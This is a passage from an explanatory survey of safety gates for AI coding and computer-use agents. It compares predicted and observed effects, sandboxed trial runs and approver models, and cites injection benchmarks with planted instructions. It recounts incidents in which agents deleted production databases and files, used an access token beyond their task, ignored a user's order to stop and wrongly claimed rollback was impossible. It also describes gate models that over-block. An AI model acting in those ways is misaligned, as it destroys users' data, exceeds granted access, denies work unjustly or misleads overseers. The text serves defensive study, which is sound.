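> *ô*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *M* is the world model, each *o* is an observation, such as a screen or terminal text, and each *a* is an action. The last action is the one the agent is proposing, and *ô*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted observation. The model can look further ahead by adding its prediction to the history and predicting again, but any error carries over into the later steps.

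An exact forecast, *F(a, s)*, depends on the state of the world, but this formula uses only the agent's history instead. If the agent has never opened the Makefile, the world model has to base its prediction of what `make clean` will delete on what Makefiles usually contain, so it would probably predict an ordinary build in both workspaces.

### How SafePred decides

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a gate of this kind for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their world model is a general-purpose language model with detailed instructions. The gate works as follows:

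1. Before the task, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general rule that every action must serve the task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives it along with the task, the rules, the agent's plan, a text description of the screen and up to seven earlier steps.
3. The world model predicts how the screen will change. It also predicts the longer-term result in general terms, such as whether the action will help the task, create an obstacle or do something irreversible.
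4. It lists the rules that the predicted result would break and explains why. The gate turns these violations into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published examples, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

In one example, an agent is about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicts that a password prompt will appear and that the agent will type "password" into it. The score is 0.8, so the gate blocks the action and advises the agent to leave the prompt to the user. The agent then waits at the prompt.

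Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, which judges an action from the current situation without predicting its result. OS-Harm is a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and WASP tests whether planted instructions on web pages can mislead an agent.

| | Followed the rules, OS-Harm | Completed the task, OS-Harm | Followed the rules, WASP | Completed the task, WASP |
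|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On OS-Harm, SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an agent with no gate and took about three times as long.

The evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm is much weaker than it appears from the table. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as leaving insecure code in a project. A language model judged that the agent followed the rules in 41 of them (93.2%) without a gate and in all 44 with SafePred. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed harms.

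Much of SafePred's advantage may come from its advice to the agent. When the researchers removed the advice about each blocked action, the agent still followed the rules in every long-term task but completed only 16% of those tasks. In a separate test, several guards labelled individual steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so writing out a prediction made little difference to accuracy.

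The general rule about serving the task also makes the risk score hard to interpret. One agent kept clicking the same "Edit bookmark" button, and SafePred gave the click a score of 0.8 because it would achieve nothing. The advice to stop clicking was useful, but a gate that only limits impact would not need to block the click.

### What the prediction contributes

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a gate modelled on SafePred's with newer models. One set of tasks involved digital workflows with rules about tools and information, and the other involved simulated household chores. The same model acted as agent and world model. Each cell gives the result without a gate and then with it:

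| Model | Safety score, workflows (0–100) | Completion score, workflows (0–100) | Chores completed with safety confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four models safer in the workflows, but it helped only one of them with the chores. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens in the workflows and three times as many in the chores. When the agents could choose whether to consult the world model, two of the four became less safe in the workflows. Qian and colleagues similarly found that optional simulators often failed to help the agents they tested.

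Zhao and colleagues then tested how much the content of the predictions mattered by replacing the world model's explanations with irrelevant text in workflows using Qwen3.5-27B. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains need not come from faithful use of the prediction. However, the gate still received the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so this test doesn't show that the forecast was useless. It suggests that the verdict made the agent safer and the explanation helped it find another way to finish.

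When they reversed the verdicts too, so that the gate blocked actions it had judged safe and permitted those it had judged risky, the safety score rose to 90.1 and the completion score was 13.7. The agent probably broke few rules because it got so little done, so a high safety score is weak evidence of good forecasting unless the agent also completes its tasks. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues checked the written predictions against what happened.

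### Predicting the risk of a click

An earlier study, *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could predict how serious an action's consequences would be. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as SAFE, LOW or HIGH. SAFE actions, such as following a link, have no lasting effect. LOW actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. HIGH actions, such as sending an email, have significant or irreversible consequences and may affect other people. Annotators who were unsure could perform the action and correct the label afterward.

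The researchers gave language models the page and the proposed action and told them to reason about the outcome before choosing a label. The leading models of mid-2025 averaged less than 60% accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 recognised 26% to 51% of HIGH actions, depending on the group of websites and how the researchers presented the page. In one setup, the smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 64% to 80% of HIGH actions but at most 22% of LOW ones.

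Some mistakes came from judging a button by its name. Models labeled a click on "Checkout" HIGH, although the click did not place an order on that site. Models also flagged the intermediate pages of a passport application, where nothing happens until the user presses "Submit". Zheng and colleagues suggest that guards need better world models of how websites behave.

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model trained on part of the labelled data. Training raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and its recognition of HIGH actions from 20% to 76%. On social and entertainment sites, which were absent from its training, it recognised only 67% of HIGH actions. The training data contained labels but no written outcomes, so the trained model produced only a label, and its forecast of the outcome remained implicit.

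Predicting further ahead is harder. Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict which steps in recorded runs would break a rule. Several models missed many more of the risky steps when they had to predict beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy sometimes stayed fairly high anyway, because most steps were harmless. To predict a later step, a model must also predict what the agent will do next. Part of this weakness matters less for a gate that checks every action, because it can wait until the agent proposes the later step. But waiting doesn't help if the harm is a delayed effect of an action the gate has already permitted.

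### Predictions compared with real runs

A model can choose the right label for the wrong reason, so Imgrund and colleagues tested the written predictions directly. They had a language model write 700 short shell scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. Two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), then predicted each script's output and its exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. Qwen-AgentWorld, released in June 2026, can simulate terminals and six other kinds of environment.

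The researchers ran every script in an isolated container, with limits of 30 seconds and 512 MB of memory. They counted a predicted output as correct only if it matched the real one exactly:

| What made the scripts hard | Qwen-AgentWorld, output correct | CWM, output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the outside environment, such as the network or clock | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
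| Random results or an uncertain order of events | 31% | 9% |
| Details of particular software versions | 41% | 9% |
| Heavy computation | 48% | 31% |
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% |
| Comments containing instructions to the model | 96% | 55% |
| All 700 scripts | 48% | 23% |

Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 91% of the 700 scripts, and CWM for 77%. Always predicting success would have scored 87%, because 612 of the scripts finished normally. For the 13 scripts that ended in an error, Qwen-AgentWorld was correct 31% of the time and CWM 8%. For the 75 that ran out of time or memory, the figures were 49% and 1%.

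A bias towards predicting success is dangerous when one command depends on an earlier one succeeding. For example, a script might copy a database and then delete the original without checking the copy. If the disk is full, the copy fails and the script destroys the data. A model with this bias will predict that the data is safe in its new location.

Both models also underestimated how long scripts would run. When Imgrund and colleagues raised the time limit to an hour, the models' predictions were too short in 95% of the cases tested. In 21% of cases, the script was still running after an hour. CWM predicted a running time of less than one second in 90% of cases, and Qwen-AgentWorld did so in 19%. No program can predict every running time, but that alone doesn't explain errors this large.

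The researchers designed the scripts to be hard and tested only two open models of about 30 billion parameters, so these figures don't estimate how often a gate would fail in ordinary work. They also ran CWM with instructions written for Qwen-AgentWorld, because CWM had no official instructions for simulating a terminal.

Exact matching counts a prediction as wrong even for differences that don't matter to a gate, such as a printed time that is one second off. It also misses effects that don't appear in the output. If a script silently deletes a folder, a model can correctly predict the empty output without predicting the deletion. A test for gates would compare the predicted effects with those of a real run.

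### Filling gaps with typical values

In the example of the unset `GITHUB_WORKSPACE` variable, the world model did not predict the deletion of system programs because it treated the variable as having its usual value. Its prediction would have been correct on one of GitHub's build servers, where the variable is set.

Qwen-AgentWorld made the same kind of mistake with a script that asked for the status of a network connection called `eth0`. It predicted that the connection was up, reasoning that this is typical of such an environment, but the test machine had no connection with that name. Both models made a similar mistake with a script that used the new `-A` option of the program `du`. They had learned what the option does and predicted that the command would work, but it failed because the test machine had an older version of the program. More training on recent software wouldn't have fixed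 this, because the correct prediction depended on which version was installed.

A model can also state a prediction with more certainty than the facts allow. For the script in which three processes race to write one letter each, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted only the order XYZ and explained it by how the operating system queues processes. The real run produced YXZ. Because the processes race, the prediction should have listed several possible orders.

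Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model facts about the machine and letting it look up more. They also suggest fixing random numbers and the current date before the prediction and using the same values in the real run. If the order of events is uncertain, the gate can compare several predictions. This helps only when the predictions vary. If ten predictions all wrongly assume that `GITHUB_WORKSPACE` is set, they will match and be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that the forecast is reliable.

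### When a plausible prediction leaves out the deciding fact

Even a correct prediction can be a poor basis for a decision. Suppose an agent wants to install a software update from an unverified website. A world model correctly predicts that the update will install successfully, but the prediction omits the update's source, which is the reason the action should have been stopped. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety sufficiency" for predictions that preserve the information needed to decide under the policy in force.

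They built a test called SafeWebWorld to measure this. Each case gives the model four inputs: the user's goal, a security policy, a description of the web page and a proposed action. The model must return a predicted result, the evidence relevant to security, a judgment of whether the consequence is safe, a risk score and one of three decisions:

- EXECUTE, if the policy permits the action as it stands.
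- ASK, if the user's intent, authority or the scope of the request is unclear and the user could settle it.
- BLOCK, if the policy prohibits the action whatever the user answers.

The final test has 3,000 cases, of which 600 call for EXECUTE, 409 for ASK and 1,991 for BLOCK.

Human reviewers with AI assistance judged 3,000 predictions from ten open models, each covering the same 300 cases, and found 86.1% plausible. For the unsafe cases, the models' evidence contained only 23% to 38% of the words in the reference evidence, depending on the model. Counting shared words misses correct evidence given in different words, so these figures probably understate how much of the evidence the models identified. The reviewers judged plausibility from the text alone, since nobody carried out the actions.

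One model, WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, chose EXECUTE in only 2 of the 2,400 unsafe cases (0.08%) and permitted nearly all the safe actions. But it never chose ASK in the 409 cases that called for it, and nearly always chose BLOCK instead. A gate built on this model would refuse actions that it could have permitted after asking the user one question. This problem wouldn't show up in a test with only two answers, safe and unsafe, where the model would look almost perfect.

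Larger commercial models had trouble with ASK too, and they permitted more unsafe actions. On a subset of 300 cases, GPT-5.6 chose EXECUTE in 11.3% of the unsafe cases and recognised 14.6% of those that called for ASK. Claude Opus 4.8 chose EXECUTE in 12.9% of the unsafe cases and recognised 4.9% of the ASK cases. Instructions and settings differed between providers, so these figures allow only a rough comparison between the two models.

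Hu and colleagues also tested whether a written prediction improves the decision. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the original inputs, its own earlier prediction, or both. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it got right for EXECUTE, ASK and BLOCK:

| Information given to Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced accuracy | ASK cases recognised | Unsafe actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 90.4% | 75.6% | 0% |
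| Prediction only | 54.3% | 3.2% | 16.0% |
| Both | 74.7% | 26.4% | 0.8% |

Adding the prediction made Llama perform worse, although it still had all the original information. Most of the loss came from cases where it should have asked the user. Adding the prediction made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B, which rarely chose ASK in any version. A gate that writes out a prediction should therefore keep the original inputs beside it, and its designers should test whether the prediction helps.

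Training the models to report evidence didn't reliably solve the problem. Hu and colleagues trained both models on reference answers that included the evidence and the correct decision. Llama's evidence score rose from 23% to 88%, but the share of ASK cases it recognised fell from 74% to 0.5%. Most of this loss happened in an earlier stage of training, before the final updates. BLOCK was almost five times as common as ASK in the training data, which may have biased the model towards refusing. Qwen's evidence score rose from 29% to 93%, and the share of ASK cases it recognised rose from almost zero to 26%. Since the evidence score counts shared words, both models' gains on it may partly reflect learning the benchmark's phrasing.

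Each trained model assigned a numerical score to every possible decision, and those scores still separated ASK cases from BLOCK cases fairly well. The researchers combined both models' scores and fitted a new rule for choosing between the decisions, which raised balanced accuracy on the full test to 96%.

That recovery largely disappeared in a harder test with 30 sets of three closely matched cases, which differed in what the user had authorised. The combined system got all three decisions right in fewer than three of the 30 sets on average, while the original Llama did so in 22. In the development data, ASK was usually correct for payment and permission cases. The system chose ASK for nearly all of these cases and blocked only 9% of the actions it should have. It had apparently learned which kinds of action usually call for a question, but not how to check whether the user had authorised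 that particular action.

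## Running the action on a copy first

Several of the world models' mistakes came from facts about a particular machine, such as an unset variable or an older version of a program. Nobody has to supply those facts for a trial run, because the copy has them. Programmers already do something like this in a few settings, but some of their tools only calculate what would happen instead of running the action.

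### Executing and calculating

In a database transaction, a program runs its commands and then either commits, which makes the changes permanent, or rolls back, which discards them. Suppose an agent wants to delete every customer who hasn't logged in since 2020. Inside a transaction, the database deletes the rows and returns the number it removed, and other users normally see no change until the commit. If the number is 40,000 and the agent expected 12, the gate can roll back the deletion. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task, whose changes become final only if the task meets its conditions.

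Terraform, a program for managing servers and other infrastructure, calculates changes before making them. The user writes a description of the servers they want. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the description and lists the changes that would make them match, without carrying any out. This works well because Terraform will make the changes itself, and each is a standard operation such as creating or replacing a server. But since nothing has run, the plan can't show whether a new server will start properly or which customers will lose service while it replaces an old one.

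Many shell commands have a "dry run" option that prints what the command would do. The option is only as accurate as its programmer made it, and some dangerous commands lack one, including `find`, which can delete every file that matches a pattern. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes `try`, a program that previews any command's changes to files by executing it. `try` places a temporary layer over the file system. The command reads the real files through the layer, but its changes stay in the layer. Afterward the user sees a list of the changes and can apply all, some or none of them. In one example, a language model writes a script to clean up the script's own folder. If the user runs it from certain locations, it deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Under `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` in the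 list of deletions and discards the changes.

### A gate that runs each command first

Wu and colleagues published a gate of this kind, called CAPER, in October 2026. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and the container has no network access. Each time the agent proposes a shell command, CAPER does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with a time limit, recording which files the command opens, which processes it starts and which addresses it tries to reach. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
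3. It condenses this record into a short report of changed files, connection attempts, output and reads of credentials. The report also lists what a process had read before it produced output or tried to connect. For small text files it includes the changed lines.
4. A separate language model, the approver, receives the report along with the user's task, the conversation so far and the command. It decides whether the effects are within the task.
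5. If the approver allows the command, the container stays as the command left it and the agent receives the output. Otherwise CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

An allowed command therefore runs only once. Condensing the raw record matters because most of it is routine activity, such as loading system libraries. In one of the two tests, the median record was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report also includes a count of the events it leaves out, and the approver is told not to treat a lack of network activity as proof of safety.

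### How much harm it prevented

For that test, Wu and colleagues used 682 tasks from *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of development requests that can go wrong. In 275 of them, a file or a tool's output contains planted instructions. In 174, a reasonable request invites a mistake, and in 233 the user explicitly asks for something that the state of the workspace shows to be dangerous.

The second test, YoloFS-Ext, is built from 13 small projects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request didn't mention. The tool may be a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program whose source code is missing. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differs. Blocking the tool in a twin is always a false block.

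The comparison included CARE, the rule-based checker; three guard models that classify text as safe or unsafe; Claude Code's auto mode; and YoloFS, which stages an agent's file changes for review. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent throughout, and GPT-5.6 Luna made the decisions for CAPER and auto mode.

| Gate | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous twin tasks ending in harm | Dangerous twin tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
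|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

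With CAPER, harm still occurred in 6.7% of the SABER tasks, compared with at least 14.8% with the existing systems, and in 7.8% of the dangerous twin tasks, compared with at least 35.3%. Qwen3Guard has a perfect score in the last column only because it blocked nothing in that test. TS-Guard did worse than having no gate. It blocked 39% of all commands in that test but stopped the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks, and may have kept the agent from reading the tool before running it.

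The twin test suits CAPER because the test's designers hid the harm where a gate that reads only the command can't detect it. SABER is a more neutral test, although Wu and colleagues corrected its automatic grading after finding false alarms. Under the original grading, CAPER still had the lowest rate of harm, at 9.0% against at least 16.0% for the others. The two Claude Code rows give the best evidence that trial runs caused the improvement, because the agent, the model making the decisions and the surrounding software were the same in both. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER cut the rate of harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine tenths on the twin test.

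The 1.0% false-block rate doesn't measure how often CAPER would interrupt other work. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without a gate. SABER has no harmless twins, so it's unknown how many of those blocks were mistakes.

### Predicted against observed effects

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the approver needed a trial run or whether a good prediction would have been enough. They kept the same approver and changed only its evidence. In one version it received the conversation and the command. In another it also received a prediction by GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the command and the files the command referred to, up to three levels deep and up to 16 files and 32 KB. The full version replaced the prediction with CAPER's report of observed effects.

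| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction reduced harm about as much as observation did. The harm rates, 3.9% with predictions and 7.8% with observations, differ by only four tasks, too few to show that prediction is better at stopping harm. But the approver with predictions still blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, while the approver with observations blocked one.

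A gate that blocks whenever it is unsure can stop harm without knowing what a command does. In a dangerous task, the prediction either revealed the damage or left the approver uncertain, and the approver was likely to block the command in both cases. To permit a harmless command, the approver had to be confident that nothing else would happen, and a prediction often couldn't provide that confidence.

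Prediction did worst on the compiled programs. The predictor couldn't read them, and the approver blocked all 24 harmless ones, compared with 20 when it had no prediction. Predictions helped somewhat with plain scripts, where false blocks fell from 17 to 12 out of 26. The approver still often blocked short, readable scripts, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. A better predictor might get more of the scripts approved, but it would have to analyse machine code to help with the compiled programs. The trial run only had to execute them and compare the files before and after.

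In one case, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`. The Makefile's target performed a database migration (a change to the database's structure) but also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested. CAPER ran it and reported that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver concluded that data had disappeared with no backup and blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, made a copy of the database and ran only the script, which left the tables intact.

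The approver never learned which tables were gone and had to infer the loss from the file's size. The target had compacted the database after dropping the tables. If it hadn't, the file would probably have stayed the same size, and the report would have shown only that the file had changed. A trial run replaces prediction only for the effects it measures, so a gate for database work should compare tables and row counts as well as files.

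The content of the changes matters for text files too. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from tools that overwrote a file, because deletions are obvious from the list of files alone.

### Showing the effects to the acting agent

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show the observed effects to the agent instead of a separate approver. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes, lists them for the agent after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them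 permanent.

In a test with 11 tools that had hidden destructive effects, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight cases. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. In one of these, a tool that was supposed to deploy a project to a staging folder copied the source code there and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but thought it was part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three cases, because YoloFS had not yet applied them.

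Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 102 dangerous twin tasks. The agent undid something in 66 of them, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. These figures describe the files just before the user's review, so they leave out YoloFS's last safeguard. How much the review helps depends on how carefully people read a long list of changes.

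Reviewing changes afterward can't help with a stolen password, so YoloFS also asks the user before letting a command open a sensitive file. The version that Wu and colleagues tested blocked nothing, which may partly explain why about as much harm occurred on SABER with it as with no gate.

### Messages, payments and other machines

Discarding the copy can't undo an email that a program has already sent, so CAPER's container has no network access. The report still shows where the program tried to connect and what it had read beforehand. But a program that can't connect often stops early, so the trial doesn't show what it would have done next. In the July incident, an agent erased a live website's database. If that database was on another machine, a trial without network access would have shown a failed connection rather than 22 emptied tables, and the gate would still have needed to find out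 what was at that address.

Some systems hold outgoing requests instead of refusing them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) stops each request at a proxy, checks everything the command has done so far against a policy, and then forwards the request or drops it. If the command breaks the policy later, the forwarded request has already been sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps messages in an outbox until the agent's whole task has passed its checks. This works for an email that needs no immediate answer, but not for a purchase whose order number the next step requires. *ShellVis* (2026) suggests letting the user type in the response they expect so that the trial can continue, but everything the trial shows after that depends on the user's guess.

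Another approach is to let the change happen and reverse it if necessary. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the old contents of database rows before an agent changes them through a supported connection, so that the system can restore them. For a payment, the nearest equivalent is a refund, if the seller agrees to one. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects that a system can hold back, effects it can reverse after they happen, and irreversible effects, which it releases only at the final commit. A gate still needs a forecast for irreversible effects, because it can't try them out. In practice, few systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

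### When the trial differs from the real run

The safest design is to keep the result of the trial, as CAPER does. If the gate discards the trial and runs the command again, the second run may differ because somebody has edited the Makefile in between or because racing processes finish in a different order. HashiCorp similarly warns that changes made after an early Terraform plan can alter its final effect, and advises users to recheck the final plan before applying it. When the gate keeps the trial's result, any random outcome the approver judged is the one that takes effect.

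When several people or agents share files, copying the trial's version of a file into the real workspace can erase an edit that another person or agent made in the meantime. Atomix delays a commit until no earlier conflicting work on the same resource can still arrive. The problem didn't arise in CAPER's tests because each agent had its own container.

A trial also has to end, so it can miss effects that come later. If a command schedules a program to run at midnight, the report can show the new schedule but not what the program will do. CAPER's approver therefore has instructions to consider delayed behaviour. A malicious program can also detect that it is in a test environment, or wait until the trial is over. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to CAPER in this way.

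The copy may also be too simple. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* describes a system that repairs server failures and tests each repair on stand-ins for the real servers. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulation follows the repair's effects for 60 simulated seconds. It therefore misses any fault that takes ten minutes to develop or that the stand-ins don't imitate. This test is closer to a world model than to a trial run, because the repair never acts on the real software.

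Cordon's copies contain real files but leave out some large folders, including `.git`, to save time, so a command that uses the project's history may behave differently in the copy. How much such a gap matters depends on how the gate applies the result. An effect the trial missed should not reach the real workspace if the gate transfers only the changes it recorded, but it could if the gate runs the command again. CAPER keeps the whole container, so even changes missing from its short report become permanent.

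Even an accurate record of file operations may not show where information went. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the second may contain data from the first, because the record can't rule it out. This cautious assumption gives an upper bound on where the data could have gone, and it causes some false blocks. For example, a text search through every folder opens files containing secrets, and Tether then treats the agent as if it had read them.

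Trial runs added little time or expense in these tests. CAPER's snapshots, tracing and clean-up added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver took another 3.2 seconds at the median, about as long as it took without the report. Model use cost $0.019 per SABER task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without trial runs and $0.006 for an agent with no gate, so most of the increase over the ungated agent came from the approver. Guo and colleagues report that saving and restoring state made administration tasks take 1% to 3% longer. The overhead can be greater for larger systems. Cordon copies the workspace before running a command, so its start-up time grows with the size of the project, and a faithful copy of a company's live database may be too expensive to make for every command.

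### Seeing the effect and judging it

An approver that has a perfect list of effects must still decide whether the user wanted them. When a weaker model filled CAPER's approver role, giving it the observed effects cut the share of harmless twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm in the dangerous tasks rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report of effects helped it approve harmless commands, but it also approved many harmful ones even though the report showed their damage.

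The stronger approver made some of the same mistakes. In 5 of the 8 dangerous tasks that ended in harm under CAPER, the tool had deleted a file. The report lists deletions plainly, so the approver probably saw the deletion and accepted it. On SABER's data-destruction tasks, 14.3% ended in harm under CAPER, no better than the 13.0% under auto mode, although CAPER did far better on tasks about tampering with code (2.6% against 17.5%). Legitimate requests often involve deleting data, so the approver can't tell from the deletion alone whether it was part of a legitimate request.

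In the twin test, the approver did best when it received only the command and the observed effects, without the request or the conversation. Harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no harmless twins. The conversation may have given it reasons to excuse the damage. But the approver didn't need the request only because every dangerous tool in that test damaged a file it should not have touched. If a user asks an agent to remove an old module, the report can show a deleted folder whether the action is right or a disastrous mistake, and the approver needs the request to tell which it is.

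## How wrong forecasts fail and where to set the threshold

A gate still has to rely on prediction for anything a trial run can't copy, such as a live database on another machine, and some of those predictions will be wrong. In the worst recent accidents, the agent deleted something. The immediate effect was obvious, but the forecast didn't include how far the deletion would spread or what else depended on the target.

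### A deletion that spread through links

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project on a Windows machine. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new one that deleted the old copy first.

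The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. By the developer's analysis, the script followed these links and deleted files in the live project. Of the 55,550 deletions in its log, only 7,332 were in the mirror. The rest included project history in `.git`, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

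All of this comes from one person's Reddit post, which is no longer available, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the file history was unrecoverable, but its source is TechRadar. The mechanism is at least plausible, since following links is a known hazard when a program deletes a folder and its contents.

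Listing the files before deleting them would have revealed the problem, because the list would have been more than seven times as long as expected. Checking the mirror folder's path would have missed it, because the links were inside the folder. A gate could also have enforced the forecast by letting the script delete only files whose real location was inside the mirror.

### Backups that went with the database

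On April 24, 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was working in the staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway, which it did with a single request using an access token from an unrelated file.

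When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", but the volume held the live database. Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. He wrote that the latest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

Accounts of what happened to the backups conflict. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data.

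Both sides agree that the request immediately deleted the live volume and that the token gave far more access than the agent needed. Only Crane describes the agent's task and the explanation it gave. An explanation that an agent writes after an accident is also weak evidence of what the agent predicted beforehand.

The recovery didn't undo all the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The impact of a deletion therefore includes the harm done before somebody restores the data, even if the restored copy is perfect.

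The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. It did not mention the live database or the backups, so a forecaster would have had to look up what the volume held and read Railway's documentation to estimate the loss.

### Mistakes about what can be undone

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approving agents' actions, describes the incident. The user had repeatedly told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a command that altered the structure of the database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then told the user that rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. The lecture is a short teaching summary, so it is better evidence for the outcome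 than for the details.

The agent made this claim after the deletion, so the claim played no part in permitting it. If a gate had received the same mistaken claim beforehand, the gate might have wrongly blocked the action. After an accident, such a mistake can lead people to abandon data they could have restored. Wrongly predicting that an action can be reversed is more dangerous for a gate, because the gate may then permit the action.

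Whether an action can be undone may depend on how the agent performs it. At the time of the PocketOS incident, deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but deleting it through the API took effect immediately. The agent used the API, so a forecast based on the dashboard would have wrongly predicted that the deletion could be undone. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

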